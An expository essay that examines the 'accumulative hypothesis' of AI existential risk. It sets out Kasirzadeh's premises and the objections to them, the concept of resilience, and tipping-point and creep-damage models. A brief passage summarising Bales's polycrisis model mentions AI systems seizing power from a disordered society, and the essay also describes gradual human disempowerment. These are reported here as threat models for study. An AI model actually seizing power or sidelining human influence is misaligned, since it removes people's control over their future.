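# Resilience Erosion and Threshold Crossing as a Mechanism of Gradual AI Catastrophe

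## The claim that AI harms wear down society until a shock brings collapse

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Most accounts of it describe a sudden event, in which a machine far more capable than people pursues a goal of its own and takes control. Some authors describe a slower route. They expect AI to do many kinds of limited damage, including to jobs, elections, computer network security, and people's trust in what they read. None of these harms would end civilization alone, but together they could leave society so weak that it collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed.

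The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named this claim the accumulative hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, a 2024 preprint published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She traces existential risk from AI to "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". These disruptions "collectively and gradually" weaken what she calls systemic resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The rival view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events. As its representative she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

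### Terms from systems analysis

Kasirzadeh builds her case with systems analysis, which studies how connected parts interact and how they can together produce behaviour that no part shows alone. She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military as subsystems, meaning parts of society that have their own dynamics but depend on other parts.

A few terms recur throughout the subject. The *state* of a system is its condition at a given moment, such as the depth of water in a bath. An *equilibrium* is a state that persists because opposing influences cancel out. With the tap running and the drain open, the bath water settles at the depth where as much leaves as enters. *Balancing feedback* counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in a cooling room. *Reinforcing feedback* enlarges a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a quiet sound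 grows into a howl. A *slow variable* changes little from day to day but governs how the system responds to fast events. Tyre tread, for example, wears away over years without the driver noticing on dry roads, until one wet morning the car skids on a bend it has often taken at the same speed.

The tyre example illustrates nearly the whole hypothesis, with the lost tread representing lost resilience and the rain representing the triggering event. Kasirzadeh does not formally define resilience, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a definition that fits her usage: how well a society can withstand and cushion a blow, recover afterwards and adjust to what has changed.

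### How a small disturbance becomes a catastrophe

In Kasirzadeh's account, a disturbance passes through four stages. It starts as a perturbation, such as a software bug in an AI model that other programs depend on, which pushes a system away from its current state. Network propagation then spreads the effects through the connections between parts, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. During amplification, the effects grow. One AI system may build on another's faulty output and make the error worse, or the disturbance may travel round a loop and come back larger. The last stage is a catastrophic transition, in which the system reaches a critical threshold and a small further push changes its entire behaviour. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass shattering under rising pressure.

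Her example is set in 2040. By then, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations have left the world so fragile that an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off market crashes, riots and wars.

The four stages describe how one disturbance spreads, which may take hours or weeks. The hypothesis is mainly about the years beforehand, when many disturbances occur and each has lasting effects. Kasirzadeh connects the two processes by claiming that as impacts accumulate, "the system's capacity for self-correction diminishes", so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce existing instabilities than to resolve them. A cyberattack in 2040 would therefore spread further than the same attack today. Much of the argument depends on this claim about self-correction, which is easy to miss beside the more vivid descriptions of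 cascades, in which a failure in one part causes failures in the parts that depend on it.

### The five premises

Kasirzadeh does not lay out her reasoning as a list of premises. Rebuilt as one, it comes to this:

1. AI repeatedly harms several subsystems.
2. The harms outpace repair, so resilience falls.
3. Weakness in one subsystem makes others more vulnerable.
4. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock has disproportionate effects.
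5. Society does not recover.

The conclusion requires all five premises. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 70 percent, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole chain about 17 percent (0.7^5). A 17 percent chance of a catastrophe this size would be alarming, but the example shows how quickly doubts about single steps add up.

The paper is strongest in showing that AI can harm several subsystems of society. Kasirzadeh covers manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers, each of which has been the subject of research. In one of her examples, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested whether AI for drug discovery could also design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. The hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against Polish civil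 society are weaker evidence, because spyware can break into a phone without AI. Her examples show that AI can do many kinds of harm, but the paper doesn't measure how often the harms occur or whether they are increasing.

Kasirzadeh has much less to say about repair. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage a year, and institutions repair a tenth of all outstanding damage each year. Damage rises until yearly repair equals yearly harm, at 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 units, and then stays there. For the decline to continue, either the harms must grow or the rate of repair must fall. If the rate halves, damage settles at 100 units. These figures are only illustrative, but in general a steady stream of harm does not cause an endless loss of resilience as long as repair increases with damage. The claim about self-correction therefore matters a great deal. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to think that damage could weaken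 repair, such as distrust that hinders a coordinated response, but she does not estimate how fast this could happen.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario always reinforces the danger, and that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. It argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and make demands, any of which could slow or reverse the process. The criticism is a little too sweeping, because Kasirzadeh does mention balancing feedback, such as prey scarcity that limits the number of predators, and asks how one might detect the point where it can no longer contain an escalating process. But balancing feedback plays no part in her scenario. Even in her surveillance example, where public resistance is the obvious check, resistance only leads the government to watch people more closely.

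Opposition seems very likely to arise, but it is less clear whether it would be strong enough, and Jedlička relies on historical analogies that he himself calls mainly heuristic. He also thinks the mere anticipation of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict, so he doesn't expect reactions to be calming in every case. Deliberate efforts at repair are hard to judge too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current work on resilience to AI harms "uneven and largely untested".

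Kasirzadeh describes the economy, politics and the military as densely connected, but her concrete cases are blackouts and automated trading, in which a failure passes quickly from one technical component to another. The claim also requires weakness to spread slowly, so that a weakened economy makes politics easier to disrupt well before anything has failed. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, presents cascading failures and the erosion of resilience as separate consequences of AI. The distinction is useful because evidence of a cascade during a crisis does not show that weakness spreads in ordinary times. Kasirzadeh adds that AI systems affect particular clusters of subsystems, so disruption follows selective pathways, but she does not say how strong the connections are or which of them matter most.

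In a footnote, Kasirzadeh puts the evaluation of threshold values beyond the scope of her paper, but suggests setting them by combining risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continuous monitoring. That is good advice for choosing a threshold, as a regulator chooses a speed limit, but the hypothesis depends on thresholds that exist whatever experts agree on, such as the speed at which a worn tyre loses its grip. For these, she points to research on tipping points, including work on the climate. She also mentions catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden transitions under gradual change, but leaves it aside as too technical. She gives no measured threshold for any society, so readers have no way yet to tell whether one exists or how near it is.

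**No recovery.** One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly interconnected. That is a reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but it does not explain why nobody would rebuild. A footnote in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions an argument that collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her claim, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", in which the catastrophe need not be permanent. The first four premises would be enough to support that version.

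She acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs dynamic models of the feedback, tests of those models against historical data and controlled experiments, and a search for early warning signals. Her paper provides none of these. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the hypothesis less plausible than the decisive view, but that could be true even if both were improbable.

Vredenburgh nonetheless uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that many people in the AI safety debate think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise. Grey and Segerie apply the label "accumulative" more broadly, to include the concentration of power and the permanent lock-in of present values, which could both happen without a collapse.

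### Two slow catastrophes that need no threshold

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales proposes the most similar hypothesis in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales breaks his model into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do in isolation. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

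He argues for INTERACTION mainly on the grounds that some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to challenges, for instance through unrest or a degraded information environment, and so make other harms worse. He also describes a loop in which disinformation disrupts society, the disruption raises unemployment, and unemployment leaves people alienated and more open to disinformation. Such loops concern him most when the intensification fades slowly from one round to the next, or not at all.

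Suppose a harm of 10 units feeds back on itself, and each round causes half as much harm as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. If each round causes nine tenths as much harm as the last, the total approaches 100, and if each causes just as much, the total has no upper limit. Below that point, total damage rises without a sudden jump as the feedback gets stronger. INTERACTION can therefore be true, and very serious, in a society without a threshold.

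The three routes Bales describes from polycrisis to catastrophe do not depend on a threshold either. Power may concentrate in a few hands and stay there; people may delegate so much to AI that they lose control of society's direction; or AI systems may seize power from a society too disordered to stop them. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study. He concedes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results by the time he wrote. He also sets aside the benefits of AI, such as better cyber defence, but acknowledges that a full evaluation must show that they would not prevent the harms. Kasirzadeh's premise about repair must be tested against those benefits too.

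In the second related scenario, gradual disempowerment, the catastrophe may look like success. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour's share of American national income, for example, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI takes over this work, that dependence ends, and institutions lose much of their reason to look after human interests. The paper compares the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

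Like Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues assume that problems in one part of society spread to others, since companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion. But in their account, institutions "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". National output might grow quickly while people lose all influence over it and, in the worst case, struggle to obtain necessities. They mention tipping points only in their list of research questions.

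For Kasirzadeh, the danger is that society loses resilience. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Such a state would be very hard to disturb, and its resilience would help make the loss of human influence permanent. The remedies can also conflict. A stronger state might reassure someone worried about collapse, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on the state to correct an economy run by AI gives it economic leverage over its citizens.

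The threshold premise separates the accumulative hypothesis from both. In the bath model, 10 percent more harm each year means 10 percent more damage in the end, and the extra damage from a shock shrinks by a tenth every year until it is negligible. Such a society could still decline a long way, but the decline would be in proportion to its causes, and people could see it and respond. With a threshold, the shocks a society has survived are a poor guide to the next one, because the slow variable has moved in the meantime. The harm that triggers collapse may be no bigger than hundreds that did not. An agency that assesses harms one at a time could correctly judge all the earlier ones tolerable and still misjudge the one that triggers collapse.

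Kasirzadeh wants researchers to stop treating the social harms of AI and its existential risks as separate subjects. The threshold connects the two by allowing small social harms to lead, through collapse, to an existential disaster. If societies have no such threshold, the harms are just as bad, but anyone calling them existential would have to argue for one of the other routes, such as concentrated power or the loss of human influence.

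## Three meanings of resilience

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on society losing resilience, a word with several meanings. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines several abilities, and a society may be good at one of them and bad at the others. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 70 definitions in the scientific literature and groups them into three families. In *Resilience*, the philosopher Henrik Thorén (2021) calls the concept "famously messy" and thinks it has become messier with time.

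### Speed of return and size of shock

*Engineering resilience* is the speed at which a system returns to its former state after a small perturbation. It is measured as a rate, such as percent per week, or as a recovery time. If a computer fault leaves a benefits office with 1,000 extra claims and the staff clear half of the remaining backlog every week, about 60 claims remain after four weeks. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 2003 blackout in Italy, which stranded 30,000 train passengers and stopped all flights. Electricity gradually came back in most places after several hours, and daily life returned to normal.

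*Ecological resilience* is the size of the perturbation that a system can take before it moves to a different state. It is measured in the same units as the perturbation, such as the share of deposits that customers can withdraw from a bank in a week before the bank fails. The United States Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives the example of a thriving city that shifts into a poverty trap. In such a trap, poverty drives away the employers and taxpayers that the city would need to escape it.

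The two measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose the fast benefits office has a small, overworked staff, and that a backlog above 2,000 claims makes so many of them quit that the office stops functioning. A second office clears only a tenth of its backlog each week, but it has reserve staff and can handle 10,000 claims. Four weeks after a surge of 1,000, the first office looks far better, with about 60 claims left against about 660. After a surge of 5,000, the first office has collapsed, while the second is slowly catching up. An inspector who had seen only small surges would have recommended copying the first office.

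In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished stability, the tendency to return quickly to equilibrium, from resilience, the ability to absorb change and persist. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically devastates Canadian fir forests. Insect and tree numbers swing wildly, so the forest is unstable in his sense, but it has persisted through centuries of outbreaks. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he gave the two ideas their present names. Engineering resilience assumes the system has one state to return to, while ecological resilience allows for several states in which it could settle.

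Even specialists confuse these meanings. In *Modeling social resilience*, Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2022) quote Holling as basing resilience on a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, but that was his definition of stability.

### Reorganisation and the adaptive cycle

*Adaptive resilience* is the capacity to reorganise and learn while keeping essential functions. Brian Walker, Carl Folke and others developed the idea for systems that combine people and nature, such as a fishing village and its fishery. It also applies to economies. Suppose a town loses its textile mills and a third of its jobs, and twenty years later its people work in hospitals and software firms for better pay. The town reorganised successfully, even though the shock pushed it into a different state. By the engineering measure it did not recover, because the mills never came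 back.

Frank Schweitzer's lecture *Resilience* (2026) uses Switzerland as a real example of adaptive resilience. In 1992, 50.3 percent of Swiss voters rejected closer integration with the European Union. Negotiations on a different arrangement began two years later and took six years, and the free movement of people came into effect in 2002. By his account, the Swiss took roughly another decade to notice improvements, and most are now content with the arrangement. He sketched his curve of falling and rising satisfaction without survey data, so the case illustrates adaptive resilience but does not measure it. An observer in 1995 would have seen mostly disappointment, so whether the response looks resilient depends on how long one waits.

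Holling and others proposed the *adaptive cycle* to describe how a system's capacity to reorganise rises and falls. In the growth phase, newcomers exploit open opportunities, as young trees do on cleared land. In the conservation phase, resources build up and connections tighten until the system is efficient but rigid, like an old forest full of dead wood. A fire or other disturbance then starts the release phase, which breaks those connections. In the reorganisation phase, survivors and newcomers combine what is left in new ways. Through these phases, the theory tracks *connectedness*, which is how tightly the parts control one another, and *potential*, which is how many alternative futures are open to the system.

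The cycle supports Kasirzadeh's worry about AI risk in a densely connected world, because high connectedness leaves a system fewer ways to respond to a disturbance. But in the cycle, reorganisation follows release, whereas she describes a collapse without recovery. The cycle can't settle the matter, since some ecologists consider it a metaphor or thinking tool and not a testable theory. Schweitzer and colleagues quote that view but claim to have found the cycle in data on real organisations. Schweitzer's case study of a software project is useful, but it is only modest evidence about civilizations. The project came to depend on one central manager, and productivity rose while robustness fell until a conflict led to the manager's removal. The project nearly failed, then spread its tasks more evenly and survived, though below its peak performance.

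Adaptive resilience has no agreed measure. Schweitzer and colleagues propose one for teams that combines robustness (R) with the propensity to change (P), each on a scale from 0 to 1. P reflects how many patterns of collaboration the team could move to. Resilience is R(1 − P) + P(1 − R). The reasoning is that change endangers a good arrangement but can help a team leave a bad one. A robust team with R = 0.9 scores 0.74 if it seldom changes (P = 0.2) and 0.26 if it changes constantly (P = 0.8). A fragile team with R = 0.2 scores 0.32 if it seldom changes and 0.68 if it changes constantly.

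Schweitzer's group describes resilience as a compromise between robustness and adaptivity, but their formula gives the top score of 1 both to a perfectly robust team that never changes and to a team with no robustness that changes as much as possible. A team halfway along both scales gets only 0.5.

### Resilience of what, to what?

Any claim about resilience should answer a question that the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues posed in 2001: resilience of what, to what? The answer matters because one part of a system can recover quickly from a shock that destroys another. The attacks of 11 September that year destroyed much of the Internet hardware in downtown Manhattan, including an exchange that, according to Schweitzer and colleagues, handled 70 percent of transatlantic traffic. But global routing was back to normal within hours because spare connections let data take other routes.

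Kasirzadeh names democratic institutions, markets and networks of social trust as systems that lose resilience, and elsewhere she writes of the global system as a whole. As for what they lose resilience to, she says a modest perturbation would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the trigger in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, which would do enormous damage even to a society that had lost no resilience. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the lost resilience contributes. A better test case would be a shock that societies have survived before.

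*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) treats resilience as the ability of people, groups and organisations to withstand disruption by AI. Its evidence includes a study in which 109 adults in Colombia kept diaries for 15 days during a strict COVID-19 lockdown. They reported less distress on days when they felt more connected to others. This finding concerns how individuals cope, and it gives little reason to expect that a parliament or a currency would withstand disruption by AI. Schweitzer and colleagues warn that the resilience of a collective is not simply the combined resilience of its members.

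The answer also depends on which of a system's functions one watches. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, suspects that science is accumulating damage hidden by its growing output. The number of publications has grown by about 4 percent a year in the modern era, yet a large project replicated only 36 of 97 published findings in psychology. Science is flourishing if its function is to produce papers, but it may be in trouble if its function is to produce reliable knowledge. Sobkowicz does not claim that a tipping point is near, because he considers the data too fragmentary. Anyone who argues that AI is eroding the resilience of the economy or the press also has to choose which function to watch.

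### Which sense the accumulative hypothesis needs

Kasirzadeh doesn't say which kind of resilience she means, and her argument depends on all three. The systemic resilience that weakens before a triggering event must be ecological, because she claims that society can tolerate only smaller and smaller shocks. A failing capacity for self-correction is closer to a loss of engineering resilience, since damage that society once repaired quickly now lingers. It could also be a loss of adaptive resilience, if the problem is that people no longer notice errors or reform their institutions. A collapse is unrecoverable only if the survivors lack the adaptive resilience to build any decent society.

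Evidence of a loss of one kind of resilience does not prove a loss of another. In the earlier example, a society repairs a tenth of its outstanding damage each year, so half of the extra damage from a shock disappears in about six and a half years. If the repair rate drops to a twentieth, that takes about thirteen and a half years. Engineering resilience has roughly halved, but the society still recovers from a shock of any size because nothing in this model can make it collapse.

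If there is a limit to the damage society can bear, the two kinds of resilience are connected. Suppose shocks of 10 units arrive every five years, and society collapses once outstanding damage exceeds 40. At the higher repair rate, damage never climbs above about 24. At the lower rate, each shock adds to more leftover damage from earlier ones, and the tenth takes the total past 40, although it is no bigger than the other nine. The best reading of Kasirzadeh's claim about self-correction is probably that slower repair leaves less margin to absorb the next shock. But the limit of 40 is an assumption, and without a limit, slower repair only raises the level of damage society lives with.

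Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes local recoveries while overall fragility grows. Her hypothesis is therefore consistent with society bouncing back from most small harms, as the fast benefits office did. This means that such recoveries can't count strongly against the hypothesis, and slow ones can't establish it. Direct evidence would have to concern how large a shock society can bear.

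### Resilient things that nobody should want

Harmful states can also be highly resilient, and Carpenter and colleagues gave polluted water supplies and dictatorships as examples. Schweitzer describes a "tragedy of the social planner", in which a government steers society into a state that performs well but is unstable. A scandal or a jump in the oil price then pushes society into an inferior state that resists change, such as autocracy, corrupt administration or widespread distrust of elected representatives. He calls this pattern recurrent but does not count how often it occurs.

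The idea nevertheless exposes a gap in Kasirzadeh's argument. A collapse is permanent only if the state that follows it is itself very resilient. She therefore has to show both that the present order is fragile and that its miserable successor would be durable. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, and her paper concentrates on the first.

A harmful institution can also persist inside a society that is otherwise doing well. Sobkowicz gives the example of competitive grant review, in which researchers judge one another's proposals. The physicist Leo Szilard satirised it in 1948 as a way to slow science down, and in a later field experiment reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower marks. Yet it has become the main source of research money in many countries. If Sobkowicz is right about the harm, the resilience of grant review harms the science it is supposed to serve, and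 science might be more resilient without it.

A society that survives by changing beyond recognition is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues mention ancient Rome and Jerusalem as cities that people rebuilt after repeated attacks, though a resident of one century might not have recognised the rulers, religion or language of another. Sobkowicz requires a resilient system to keep its essential function and identity, so by his definition a complete transformation would be a failure. Liu and colleagues, however, include the capacity to transform in adaptive resilience. Walker and colleagues avoided this disagreement in 2004 by giving that capacity a separate name, "transformability".

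For existential risk, resilience should mean preserving people's ability to live decent lives and shape their future. Keeping the same identity seems the wrong test, because a society that abandons its constitution and customs but leaves its descendants free and prosperous has not suffered a catastrophe. Continued functioning is not enough either. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps running after people have lost all influence over it.

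### Power, conflict and values

That last sentence is a value judgement, and some social scientists object that talk of resilience tends to hide such judgements. Lennart Olsson and colleagues, including Thorén, make this criticism in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science* (2015). They question whether society is a system with a clear boundary, an equilibrium and a function. Saying that the police or the housing market has a function suggests that everyone agrees on its purpose, but different groups want different things from it. Explaining society through feedback and self-organisation also leaves little room for deliberate action, struggles over power, and who wins or loses. Olsson and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on several approaches, including the social sciences' own concepts, instead of unifying them under resilience theory.

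In Kasirzadeh's account, for example, AI surveillance weakens democratic institutions. A government could claim that the same surveillance adds to resilience because it helps restore order after unrest. Both claims could be true, since the first is about citizens' freedom and the second is about the government's hold on power. A writer who calls either one "society's resilience" is taking a side without saying so.

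Modellers can make some of this explicit. Schweitzer and colleagues include power and conflict in their calculation of a team's robustness. They represent the team as a network in which relations can be friendly or hostile. A member's total influence is their own importance plus that of their allies, minus that of their enemies, with each ally's or enemy's importance weighted by the strength of the relation. For example, a manager of importance 5 with a lukewarm ally (importance 3, weight 0.5) and a determined opponent (importance 4, weight 1) has a total influence of 5 + 1.5 − 4 = 2.5.

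Schweitzer's group also rejects the assumption that resilience means preserving the status quo, noting that newcomers get a chance when established members leave. Schweitzer questions whether volatile organisations have a normal state, because the next shock usually arrives before they have recovered from the last. He looks instead for a cycle that the organisation moves through while it continues to function. If whole societies are like this, their engineering resilience is hard to define, because they have no fixed state to return to.

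This answers the critics better for teams than for nations. Schweitzer and colleagues study groups of around a hundred people with a common goal, and they state that their models are not suited to advising societies on resilience. A software team can agree that it wants working software, but people in a country disagree about the goal, and better data on who supports whom would not resolve that. Schweitzer's remarks about autocracies and referendums rely on analogy with the organisations his group has measured.

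The objection is a bigger problem for the accumulative hypothesis's account of the path to catastrophe than for its end point, since almost nobody's values favour extinction or permanent ruin. The hypothesis requires adding up harms over decades, and people with different politics will disagree about which events count as harms. Mass protests, a wave of bankruptcies or falling trust in a dishonest government could each be damage or the start of a repair.

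## How slow change can end in a sudden shift

A limit to the damage a society can bear need not be an assumption. It can arise from feedback inside the society, and a single equation is enough to show how:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the health of a society's institutions, on a scale where 1 is healthy and −1 is failed. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which health changes, and it is positive when health is improving. The term r represents outside conditions, such as the state of world trade or the amount of fraud institutions face, and a lower r means worse conditions. The term x is reinforcing feedback. Courts that work well give people a reason to obey the law and pay taxes, which helps the courts keep working, while failing courts lose that support. The term −x³ is balancing feedback, which is weak in the middle of the scale and strong at the extremes, so health cannot rise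 or fall forever.

According to *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020), researchers have used equations of this form in ecology, climate science and economics. The numbers below illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real society.

### Two stable states and the edge between them

When r = 0, health stays constant at 1, 0 or −1. The healthy state, at 1, is stable. If health slips to 0.9, the equation gives 0.9 − 0.729, or about +0.17, so health climbs back. The failed state, at −1, is stable for the same reason. But 0 is a tipping edge, so health rises to 1 if it starts at 0.1 and falls to −1 if it starts at −0.1. Ecologists call the healthy and failed states *alternative stable states* because the system can stay in either one under the same outside conditions. *Resilience and Resource Management* takes its definition of the term from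 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and adds that different processes maintain each state.

Now let conditions slowly worsen.

| Outside conditions (r) | Healthy state | Tipping edge | Failed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −1.09 |
| −0.35 | 0.71 | 0.43 | −1.14 |
| below −0.385 | none | none | below −1.15 |

As r falls from 0 to −0.2, health drops by only 12 percent, but the distance from the healthy state to the tipping edge shrinks by a third, from 1 to 0.67. At r = −0.35 that distance is less than 0.3. It measures ecological resilience because it is the largest shock the society can survive. Resilience here declines much faster than performance, so someone who watched only how well the courts and ministries were working would underestimate how much had been lost.

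The healthy state and the tipping edge meet at x = 0.58, when r reaches its threshold of −√(4/27), or about −0.385. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives −√(4/27) and +√(4/27) as the ends of the range in which both stable states exist. Once r drops below the lower end, even by a thousandth, health slides to the failed state. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

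### Crossing a level or falling to a chance shock

Suppose a financial crisis cuts health by 0.5 overnight. At r = 0, this leaves health at 0.5, well above the edge, and the society recovers. At r = −0.2, it leaves health at 0.38, still above the edge at 0.21. But at r = −0.35, health drops to 0.21, below the edge at 0.43, and keeps falling to −1.14. The crisis is the same size in all three cases, and conditions never reach the threshold.

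The same society can therefore collapse in two ways. Conditions may cross the critical level, so that it collapses without a shock, or a chance shock may cause the collapse before then. *Tipping points in open systems*, a 2011 paper on the climate, distinguishes these two and adds a third kind of shift, in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, picture a ball in one of two valleys. A hard enough shove can send it over the hill between them, or the landscape can slowly change shape until the ball's valley disappears and it rolls out by itself. A system can stay for a very long time in a valley that is not the lowest one, as diamonds do. At everyday temperature and pressure, graphite has less energy than diamond, but the hill between them is so high that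 diamonds practically never turn into graphite.

The two ways are also connected. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that a disturbance is more likely to cross the edge as conditions deteriorate. Suppose, for example, that one unit of time is a year and that small random shocks keep health wandering about 0.1 either side of 1 when r = 0. Hendrik Kramers's formula, a standard result from physics, then gives an average wait of more than a million years for a collapse. With the same shocks at r = −0.2, the average wait is about 350 years. The formula assumes that shocks are small and independent, but real societies also face wars and pandemics, which can be enormous. Shocks like those would make the wait much shorter in either case and less dependent on r.

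Hagstrom and Levin give the fall of the socialist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Black Monday stock market crash as examples of sudden social shifts. They think that internal dynamics often matter more in such cases than any outside shock. They may be right, but they do not fit a model to either event. A sudden collapse alone is poor evidence of lost resilience. Boettiger and colleagues note that a large enough change from outside can transform a system abruptly without any threshold.

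### Why restoring the old conditions may not help

Suppose conditions slip to r = −0.39 and the institutions fail. The government then restores r to −0.35, a level at which they used to work. Health rises only to −1.14, because the society is now below the threshold between the working and failed states. Even at r = 0, health reaches only −1. The failed state disappears only when r climbs above +0.385, and health then jumps to more than 1.15.

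Undoing the shift takes better conditions than those under which it happened, which is called hysteresis. A government that acted at r = −0.38 would only have had to stop conditions from getting worse, but after a seemingly trivial delay to r = −0.39, it would have to improve them by nearly 0.78.

The equation also allows another route to recovery. At r = 0 the edge lies at 0, so if an effort lifted health directly from −1 to just above 0, the reinforcing feedback would then carry it back to the healthy state. Outside help with rebuilding courts, banks and a police force might work like this. Hysteresis is therefore a reason to expect recovery to be difficult, and it gives some support to Kasirzadeh's fifth premise, that society does not recover, but it doesn't make collapse permanent. The equal distances on either side of zero are specific to this equation. In another system the way back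 could be much shorter, or, as Hagstrom and Levin warn, there might be none.

### Decline without a threshold

A different society might follow a simpler rule:

dx/dt = r − x

In this model, health settles at r. If conditions worsen and r falls from 1 to 0.9, health also falls to 0.9, and it returns to 1 if r does. As in the earlier bath model, decline is proportional to its causes. This society has no failed state, so no shock can trap it in one.

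The two societies differ because only one has strong reinforcing feedback. A threshold requires a range of the scale where a small decline causes further decline faster than the balancing feedback can correct it. In the first equation, that range runs from −0.58 to 0.58. The second equation has no such range, and adding a little reinforcing feedback would only make the decline steeper, as in Bales's loop between disinformation and unemployment when each round does less harm than the one before.

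The reinforcing feedback that makes the collapse so sudden also sustains the institutions until then. Halving its strength in the first equation moves the threshold from −0.385 to −0.136, so the healthy state collapses under milder conditions, but the drop is smaller.

An observer cannot tell from a falling indicator which society they live in. Suppose an index of institutional health reads 1, then 0.88, then 0.71. In the first society, r has gone from 0 to −0.2 to −0.35, and in the second, from 1 to 0.88 to 0.71. If r now falls by another 0.04, the index drops below −1.15 in the first society but only to 0.67 in the second. Fitting a curve to the three readings would not help, since nobody measures r on a common scale, and a smooth decline can speed up just because conditions are worsening faster.

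It would be more informative to check whether health returns when earlier conditions return, or whether similar places under similar conditions fall into separate groups. Liu and colleagues describe such groups in Africa, Australia and South America, where tree cover clusters into forest, savanna and treeless land, and rainfall determines how resilient each is. Countries are harder to compare, because a cluster of failed states could reflect a shared history or the same hostile neighbour. How quickly a society recovers from small shocks may be another clue, although Boettiger and colleagues describe a smooth decline in which recovery also slows.

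### Damage that builds up without healing

Sudden failure doesn't require two stable states. A metal part that carries a constant load at high temperature slowly develops tiny holes and cracks, a process engineers call creep. *Equation informed time reparametrization for physics informed neural networks* (2026) sets out the standard law for it, named after Lazar Kachanov and Yuri Rabotnov. Let ω be the fraction of the part's strength that is gone, from 0 when new to 1 at rupture. The material that remains has to carry the whole load, so the stress on it is 1/(1 − ω) times what it was at the start. With an exponent of 4, damage grows at the rate

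dω/dt = C/(1 − ω)⁴

where C is the rate for an undamaged part under that load. Solving this gives ω = 1 − (1 − t/T)^(1/5), where T, the lifetime, is 1/(5C).

If damage starts accumulating at 0.5 percent a year, the part lasts 40 years. Damage is only 13 percent in year 20 and 37 percent in year 36. An inspector in year 20 who projected the average rate so far would expect the part to last about 155 years in total. The part fails at year 40 without a shock or any increase in load. If the load had been a tenth heavier, it would have failed almost a third sooner.

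Unlike metal parts, societies can often repair themselves. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* adds healing to a law of this kind and finds that a disturbed system can then either return to equilibrium or rupture. In the 40-year example, if repair removes a tenth of all outstanding damage each year, damage settles below 7 percent. But if the initial damage rate rises from 0.5 percent a year to more than 0.82 percent, repair can't keep up and damage grows until the system ruptures. Even at 0.5 percent a year, a shock that raises damage above about 41 percent also leads to rupture.

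In the earlier example, AI adds a steady 5 units of harm a year, and damage always levels off. Under the creep law, damage causes more damage, and adding repair produces a safe level of damage with a threshold above it. Kasirzadeh's second premise, that harms outpace repair, therefore cannot be judged from present rates alone. A society might repair damage as fast as it occurs and still be unable to cope with a moderate increase.

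### Science as a structure under load

Sobkowicz applies this branch of mechanics to science as an institution. Competition for grants and the pressure to publish act as the load. The damage is a loss of capacities, such as the ability to check published results or attract talented people, and the remaining capacities have to carry the whole load. He adds a term for corrosion, damage that occurs without any load, such as exaggeration by universities. A study of 462 press releases on biomedical research found that a third or more overstated causes, health advice or relevance to humans, and most of the exaggeration passed into the news.

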